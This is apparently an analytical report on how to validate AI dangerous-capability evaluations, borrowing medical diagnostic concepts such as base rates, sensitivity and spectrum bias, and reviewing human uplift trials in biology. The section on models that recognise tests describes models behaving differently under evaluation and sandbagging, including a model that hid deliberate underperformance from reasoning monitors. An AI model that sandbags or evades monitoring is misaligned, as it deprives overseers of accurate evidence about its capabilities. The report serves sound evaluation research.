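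In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in R-Judge, in which a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. They ran R-Judge and three other agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

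Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when asked, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but it was among the weakest on a hard science exam. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may therefore partly reflect a lack of ability.

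Whether these benchmarks measure safety or only general capability depends on the scoring. When Wang and colleagues scored R-Judge by averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, was 0.71, but it fell to 0.16 when they counted only accuracy on safe records. AgentHarm scores correlated strongly (0.72) with results on a separate test of harmful answers to jailbreaks, even after the researchers adjusted for academic knowledge. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so this agreement is evidence that AgentHarm measures what it should. The evidence is weak because there were only 19 models and the plausible range for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

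One of their own early findings shows that results from a small set of models can be misleading. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The developer of the hypothetical virology test could make similar comparisons. Scores should agree with those from other tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and they should measure something beyond general ability. The second condition is hard to meet because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns found that some statistical methods for extracting separate capabilities from benchmark scores mostly recover model size. A stronger check would be to remove virology from a model's training data. If the model's virology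 score fell while its chemistry and mathematics scores stayed the same, the test would probably be measuring virology.

Evaluators must also check that the questions cover the whole capability, which the 107 text-only virology questions do not. Caban cites an analysis that shows a larger gap. It compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with capabilities named in EU policy, and none of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers have private tests in some of these areas, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

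Questions can also be too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks distinguished poorly between the best models. A benchmark on which every new model scores 95% may still help with diagnosis, but it is almost useless for forecasting because it shows little about whether capabilities are still increasing.

Finally, a result may not hold outside the test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real use. No study got the top rating for generalising. The researchers suggest that for the most dangerous properties, that rating may be impossible to achieve responsibly,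 because a fully realistic test could itself cause harm.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and respond differently, which is probably the most important difference between AI evaluations and biomarkers. The amount of chloride in sweat, for example, doesn't depend on whether a doctor plans to measure it.

Recent models often recognise tests. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than earlier models had, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. The company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". A year earlier, it had withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, as described in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The tests put the model in extreme situations in which it might commit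 blackmail or attempt murder. It often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation.

Those tests concerned what a model chooses to do. The worry in a dangerous-capability evaluation is that a model will deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when its staff told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without being caught, it could do so undetected by systems that monitor its written reasoning. Because the evidence came largely from cases in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, it shows that Astra can hide its abilities, not that it does so unprompted. Even so, this ability weakens any argument that rules out sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning.

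Sandbagging would affect the three purposes in different ways.

In a diagnostic evaluation, deliberate underperformance by the model makes low scores less trustworthy, but high scores remain mostly reliable. A model can't answer hard virology questions correctly without knowing the material, unless the answers have leaked. The evaluator can therefore still conclude that a capability is present, but she needs more evidence to conclude that it is absent. If she can train the model further, a sudden jump in its score after a little training would suggest that the original score understated its capability.

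For a prognostic evaluation, the main danger is that sandbagging increases from one version to the next. Suppose four successive versions could score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, but sandbagging lowers their scores to 40%, 45%, 48% and 50%. An evaluator following the trend would conclude that progress has almost stopped and predict a score of about 51% for the next version, which might be capable of 80%. If sandbagging lowered every version's score by the same amount, the scores would be too low but would still show the correct rate of progress.

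A predictive evaluation can go wrong if the developer puts a model in the wrong group or if the safeguard looks more effective than it is. As an example of the first error, suppose a misuse filter reduces novices' success by 20 percentage points on each of ten highly capable models and by 5 points on each of ten weaker ones. If three of the capable models sandbag and end up in the low-scoring group, the average reduction in that group rises to 8.5 points. The difference between the groups then shrinks from 15 points to 11.5, and the developer leaves three dangerous models without a filter. The second error is most serious for safeguards that change the model's own behaviour. A model with refusal training might refuse more reliably during tests than in real use, whereas a separate filter is less likely to behave differently.

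Defenders of the medical comparison can reply that some medical measurements also change under observation. Some people's blood pressure, for example, rises when they see a doctor. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that a reading can depend on stress, posture and whether the patient is at home or in a clinic, so a single measurement may not be enough to diagnose high blood pressure. Doctors still measure blood pressure, but they take repeated readings outside the clinic. The working group also recognises tests in which patients perform a task, such as a timed walk or a word-recall test. It classes these as measures of clinical outcomes, not biomarkers. Still, they are closer to AI evaluations than a blood test is, and a patient who doesn't try hard will do badly on them.

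Evaluators can do the same by making tests look more like ordinary use and comparing the results with records of how people use the model. This should work fairly well if recognising a test affects a model in roughly the way a clinic affects a nervous patient, but less well if the model sandbags strategically. Taking the measurement at home removes the doctor who was causing the stress, but a capable model might recognise the more realistic test too. Records of ordinary use also would not reveal a dangerous skill that nobody had asked the model to use.

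## Detecting a present capability: error rates and base rates

A test can measure virology knowledge well and still put some models on the wrong side of the line. The questions may happen to miss what a capable model knows, or an incapable model may do well on written problems and still be little help in a laboratory. To validate a diagnostic evaluation, an evaluator mainly has to count these mistakes. She runs the test on models whose true status she knows from a **reference standard**, the best available way to establish the answer. (In biology, the leading candidate is a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.)

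### Four measures from one table

A model either has the capability or lacks it, and its test result is either positive or negative. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines the usual measures for medical tests, and the same definitions work for AI models.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of capable models that test positive.
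- **Specificity** is the share of incapable models that test negative.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of models with a positive result that really are capable.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of models with a negative result that really are incapable.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the test treats models whose status the evaluator already knows. A developer with a new model has the opposite problem, since she has the result and wants to know the status. For that she needs the predictive values, which also depend on the **base rate**, the share of models that have the capability before anyone tests them. With *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *b* for the base rate, the formulas are:

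- Positive predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]
- Negative predictive value = *c*(1 − *b*) / [*c*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*b*]

Suppose developers test 1,000 models against a capability threshold, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows the results at two base rates.

| Base rate | Result | Capable | Not capable | Total | Share of results that are right |
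|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Positive | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 10% | Negative | 10 | 810 | 820 | 98.8% |
| 80% | Positive | 720 | 20 | 740 | 97.3% |
| 80% | Negative | 80 | 180 | 260 | 69.2% |

If 10% of 1,000 models are capable, the test catches 90 of the 100 capable models but also raises 90 false alarms among the other 900, so only half of its positive results are correct. Its negative results are very reliable. At a base rate of 80%, positive results are nearly always correct, but almost a third of the models that test negative have the dangerous capability.

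People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector for AI-written essays with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 1% of a group's essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written. If half are, the chance is 95%.

Working with odds is often quicker. A negative result multiplies the odds that a model is capable by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − *s*)/*c*, which is one ninth for the test in the table. At a base rate of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 before the test and 4 to 9 after a negative result, so a model that tests negative still has a 31% chance of being capable.

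### When most models are capable

A negative result therefore becomes less reliable as dangerous capabilities become more common, even if the test's error rates stay the same. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016) likewise notes that a high negative predictive value is hard to achieve when most of the people tested are ill. To restore a negative predictive value of 98.8% at a base rate of 80%, the developer would need a test that missed about 0.3% of capable models instead of 10%.

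The base rate among leading models seems to be rising. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic released one recent model in two forms because of its capabilities. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. These are decisions about particular models, and nobody has counted how many models exceed one fixed threshold, so the base rate is unknown.

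The base rate also differs between thresholds. Most leading models may now be able to give a novice some help with biology, but far fewer could replace a top specialist. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, at which a model could substitute for the specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to make a novel weapon. A negative finding is more credible at this threshold than at the lower one because the capability is probably still rare. It will become less rare with each generation of models, so developers who keep using the same test should trust its negative results less each time. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, the newest automated test for the higher threshold dates from May 2026.

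For a single new model, the base rate is a judgement about which earlier models to compare it with. One expert might look at all models of similar size and say 20%, while another looks at the same developer's last few releases and says 60%. After a negative result on the 90% test, the first should put the chance that the model is capable at 3% and the second at 14%. A developer can make the result useful to both by publishing the test's sensitivity and specificity along with the base rate it assumed.

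### Choosing a cut-off

Most evaluations produce a score, and the developer has to choose the cut-off at which a score counts as positive. If the scores of capable and incapable models overlap, any cut-off will miss some capable models, flag some incapable ones, or both. Lowering the cut-off reduces the number of capable models missed but increases the number of false alarms.

The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In AI, a miss means releasing a dangerous model without enough protection, and a false alarm means an unnecessary delay or safeguard. The next table compares three possible cut-offs for the same hypothetical test, applied to 1,000 models at a base rate of 10%. Each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, and the table shows results for three levels of harm from a miss.

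| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 60% | 1 | 360 | 361 | 370 | 460 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 1,090 |
| High | 60% | 99% | 40 | 9 | 49 | 409 | 4,009 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the high cut-off does the least harm overall. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the low cut-off does the least harm, despite its 360 false alarms. At a base rate of 80%, the low cut-off does the least harm even if the two errors are equally bad, because there are few incapable models to trigger false alarms.

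*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rule for release. If a miss is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to *L*. For *L* = 100, that means a probability of just under 1%. At a base rate of 10%, a negative result at the middle cut-off leaves a 1.2% chance that the model is dangerous, which is slightly too high, while one at the low cut-off leaves 0.2%, which is low enough. At a base rate of 80%, even a negative result at the low cut-off leaves about 6%, so the developer would need more evidence before release. A second negative result, from a test with the same error rates, would be enough if the two tests' errors were independent. They might not be, since a model that sandbagged on one set of virology questions would probably do so on another.

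The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group recommends favouring specificity when doctors screen apparently healthy people for a rare disease, because false positives lead to needless treatment and worry. It puts more weight on sensitivity when doctors test people at high risk of a disease that responds to early treatment. Testing a new leading model for cyber capabilities is now much more like the second case.

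A developer who wants to **rule out** a capability needs a test with high sensitivity, so that a capable model rarely tests negative. To **rule in** a capability, she needs high specificity, so that an incapable model rarely tests positive. The two aims usually require different tasks as well as different cut-offs. Evaluators can rule a capability out with easy tasks that any dangerous model could do, like the multiple-choice questions in the STREAM example with the 60% cut-off. To rule it in, they need a task close to the harmful act itself. A model that breaks into a well-defended system unaided clearly has the capability, but one that fails to break in might succeed with better prompting.

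Some models fall between the two, being too capable for the developer to rule the capability out but not having done enough for her to rule it in. Astra was in this range in August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule its critical cyber capabilities in or out. OpenAI later explained that a model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI could therefore rule the threshold in with one convincing demonstration of either, but could rule it out only with evidence against both.

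Developers have generally treated this middle range as dangerous. OpenAI applied its High-level biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help of the kind that worried it. According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave enough uplift to need them. These choices make sense if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but they also mean that added safeguards do not establish that a model has the capability. Google DeepMind's safety buffer, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also lowers the cut-off, but because a model might cross the threshold before the next round of tests.

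### Models near the threshold

The error rates depend on which models the evaluator used to measure them. If she validates a virology test on ten small models with almost no knowledge of biology and ten of the strongest models available, the test will probably separate the two groups perfectly. But developers mainly need the test for models close to the threshold, where a slightly unlucky set of questions could change the result. Doctors call this problem **spectrum bias**, and *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces the first report of it to Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978.

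Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a pregnancy test. In an antenatal clinic, most women are either definitely pregnant or, like the friends who came with them, very probably not. The test will look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. In another example, a doctor wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have one. A study comparing clear hospital cases with orthopaedic patients finds 97% sensitivity and specificity, so the doctor expects a positive result to be right 78% of the time. A study in the general population finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which means a positive result would be right only 50% of the time.

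Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, using 856 blood samples from residents of a German county. Their reference standard was each sample's ability to neutralise the coronavirus. They calculated the accuracy of several antibody tests on all the samples, then again without the 241 that had borderline neutralisation. One test's sensitivity rose from 85.3% to 95.9% and another's from 93.9% to 100%. The improved figures were close to those the tests' makers had published. Early in the pandemic, the makers mostly had blood from people with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and blood given before the virus existed.

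In AI, spectrum bias could be much worse, because successive models often improve in small steps and many of the models a developer worries about are near the threshold. Suppose a test has 98% sensitivity and specificity on extreme models but 65% on borderline ones, and half of the borderline models are capable. A negative result on a borderline model is then right 65% of the time, not the 98% expected from the validation study. These errors matter less if harm increases smoothly with capability, so that a model just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below, and the developer tests again soon. They matter more when a small improvement lets novices complete the last step of a procedure they previously could not finish.

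Because of spectrum effects, negative results probably lose less value over time than the fall from 98.8% to 69.2% suggests. Those figures assume that the test's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% as the base rate rises. But if models improve generally, more of the capable ones will be far above the threshold and easy to detect, while the remaining incapable ones will be close to it. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a trait that varies continuously in a population. When 20% of individuals were above the threshold, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. The trait's distribution is symmetric, so with 80% above the threshold the two figures should swap. A negative result would then be right 81% of the time, compared with 96% at the lower base rate.

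To reduce spectrum bias, an evaluator should choose reference models at many distances from the threshold and report how the test performed at each distance. Developers can do this more easily than doctors because they can save copies of a model throughout training and so obtain a series that crosses the threshold gradually. They would still have to establish the true status of each copy, which takes a lot of work. Small samples also leave the test's sensitivity uncertain. Even if a test detects all of ten capable models, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 74%. To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, the test would have to detect all of 29 capable models, and those models could not all be closely related.

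### What a clean result shows about rare harm

When the patient is the model with its safeguards, the developer often wants to know how frequently harmful answers get through. Kaur calculates how much the developer should revise their estimate of that frequency if the model gives no harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests.

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be a harm rate that the developer considers too high and *p*<sub>0</sub> one that she considers acceptable. If each prompt is an independent trial, a model with harm rate *p* gets through *n* prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Dividing this probability for the riskier model by the one for the safer model gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

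[(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

The developer multiplies her earlier odds by this number. A ratio near 1 means that the result tells her almost nothing.

Suppose a developer uses 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, to tell whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, a ratio of 0.77. If she started with even odds, a clean result lowers her probability that the rate is the higher one only from 50% to about 43.5%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is much less likely at the higher rate. A clean result on 138 prompts is then enough to halve the odds of the higher rate, and one on all 520 would divide them by about 14.

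For small harm rates, the ratio is approximately *e*<sup>−*n*(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>, so a harm ten times as rare requires ten times as many prompts. Kaur gives these numbers for distinguishing a harm rate from a rate half as large.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds | Higher rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
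| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on it, that is good evidence against harms that occur once in 100 requests, but very weak evidence against those that occur once in 10,000. Kaur argues against dismissing such tests altogether. Even one harmful answer among 520 favours the safer hypothesis over a 1% rate of harm, since a model with that rate would average about five.

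A developer can also report an upper bound on the harm rate. If none of 520 answers is harmful, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that received a million such requests could still give as many as 5,700 harmful answers.

### How often, and whether at all

A model that rarely gives harmful answers may still have a dangerous capability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. If a model can give a harmful answer once in thousands of tries, it has the knowledge, and someone may find a way to elicit that answer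 more reliably.

Some of that rise may come from the grader, which was another AI model. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 tries per question it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions whose answers were all harmless. Anyone who relies on rare outputs to prove a capability should therefore check them individually and try to reproduce them.

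Kaur also separates the two questions. A reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that the model can produce it. A clean run on a fixed list of prompts is almost no evidence about whether the model could do so under some other method, because a capable model that rarely produces harmful outputs would usually pass too. To diagnose a capability, an evaluator needs a procedure that brings it out when the model has it.

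The likelihood ratio still applies to such a procedure if *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of success on a capable model (the sensitivity) and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of apparent success on an incapable one (one minus the specificity). In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, the same as a negative result on the 90% test. A developer would need about 4,400 prompts to get as much evidence from a fixed list if the harm rate were 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the team succeeded 90% of the time on both kinds of model, its failure would not help distinguish them.

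Few developers report these figures. To measure *p*<sub>1</sub>, they need a positive control, a model that they know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but rarely publish how often their procedure succeeds on them. Spectrum bias is also a risk, since a team might easily bring out the skills of a control model far above the threshold but fail on one just over it.

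### When trials are not independent

The calculations for clean results assume that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each in response to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial would require a different expert to start again without seeing the first conversation.

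Developers should also say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found worrying responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were worrying. Readers could therefore estimate the share of prompts that produced worrying responses, but not the share of responses that were worrying, which is what matters to users.

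Even independent prompts can mislead if they differ from what the model will receive after release. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and another popular set resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the prompts resemble real attacks. Without some reason to think they do, a test in which no prompt succeeds does not establish an upper limit on how often attackers will succeed.

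Newer methods can estimate the probability of rare harms with fewer samples than a fixed list of prompts requires. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples per question, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so it suits developers better than outside evaluators. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to produce harm and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. They used 900 queries to estimate the highest risk among 90,000, and their estimates were within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse tests. Both methods assume that the test queries resemble those the model receives later.

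*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches near them for worse cases, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. So far the team has used the method on excessively long and repetitive answers, which are costly but not catastrophic. The probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. For harms too rare for any feasible benchmark, Kaur recommends that developers state that clean results cannot establish safety and name the other evidence they rely on.

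## Human uplift trials as the standard of comparison

To count a test's misses and false alarms, an evaluator has to know which models are actually dangerous. The most direct evidence would be an attack in which terrorists made and released a virus with a model's help, but evaluators can't wait for an attack or stage one. The absence of attacks does little to show that a model is safe, since it might be able to guide a novice through the whole process even if no one has tried. Doctors had a similar problem with Alzheimer's disease, which for a long time they could confirm only at autopsy.

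### Choosing a substitute

Evaluators can ask experts how dangerous a model is, have experts grade attack plans that people write with its help, or watch people attempt safe laboratory work with it. Of the three, laboratory work is closest to the actual harm. Written plans show what people produce, but a plan that reads well may fail in practice. Expert opinion is the cheapest, but experts may misjudge what novices can do.

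Even laboratory work is a stand-in for the dangerous task, because the participants make something harmless. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose checking such stand-ins by measuring how well performance on one safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks before anyone extends the findings to the dangerous one, a step that nobody can check directly.

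Measuring uplift also requires a fair comparison. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If only people with the model succeed, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, however, one lucky success could produce that warning.

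*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a full description that names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison. An evaluator could copy most of these into a context-of-use statement, and the main item to add would be the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform.

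### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

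The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for misuse. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked in an equipped laboratory with goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

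The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. Active Site gives these success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
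|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (a warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The largest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual significance cut-off of 0.05 (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). Excluding dropouts can bias a trial if the treatment affects who stays, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12. A stronger reason for caution is that the researchers tested several tasks, so one could easily look significant by chance.

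Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

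### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
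| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. There were only 17 virologists, so their ranking could be partly due to chance, though the forecasts still suggest that expert opinion is a poor reference standard for what novices can do.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

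### Similar models on written problems

AI models already did very well on biology benchmarks when the trial began. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with much the same models, but only on computer-based work. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, including exam questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio,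 and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. AI made no clear difference on a long virology design problem, where novices without it scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, which probably reduced the benefit of using AI.

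The study's design is weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants, who did most of the written questions, alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. A few people also found some questions from two of the benchmarks online. But neither problem seems likely to explain a fivefold difference on the virology test.

### Why the two results differ

When a model scores far above experts on a benchmark but a laboratory trial finds no clear uplift, whether the score is a false positive depends on the condition the benchmark was meant to detect. If the condition is that a novice can complete the laboratory work, the high scores were misleading in 2025. If it is that the model can give expert-level advice, the trial doesn't directly contradict the scores, because a novice may need more than good advice to complete the work.

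Some evidence suggests that the advice itself was bad. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a planning step in the cloning task that takes no manual skill, so a capable model should have been able to help with it. The original analysis credited 56 of the 77 people in the AI group with getting this step right, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct. Only 29 people used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 completed the task.

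If only those 29 had a real chance, up to 41% of the people who reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan succeeded, compared with 21% if 56 had one. People who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Still, the benchmarks seem to have missed a weakness in the models, especially when users wrote poor prompts, and to that extent they gave a false positive even for advice.

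The trial was also too small to measure its main outcome well. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

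Even with small numbers, the trial limits how much AI is likely to have helped. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate was probably below 13%, well under the 27% that the median forecaster expected. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate, but not with a fivefold increase. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect is small enough to accept, and they use a fivefold increase as their example of the smallest uplift that would cause concern. By that standard, the trial is fairly good evidence against a large uplift from mid-2025 models in these conditions, but it is much less informative for a developer who would worry about a doubling.

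But the size of the trial can't explain why novices gained so much more at a computer than in the laboratory. I think the main reason is that the two studies measured different conditions. With similar models, novices could answer written questions they couldn't answer before, yet most still couldn't do the laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching them. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

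Some of a model's capability is lost in use even before laboratory work begins. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result is doubtful because the exam's questions were online, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's own score is always an upper limit on what its users can achieve.

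These results support the hypothetical diagnostic statement's rule that a high virology score should lead to a human trial rather than be treated as conclusive.

### Experts, time and intent

Active Site's trial differed from a real attack in some ways, and these differences do not all affect the result in the same direction. Some made success easier than it would be in reality. Participants had a working laboratory and the right materials somewhere in the inventory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain both. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project.

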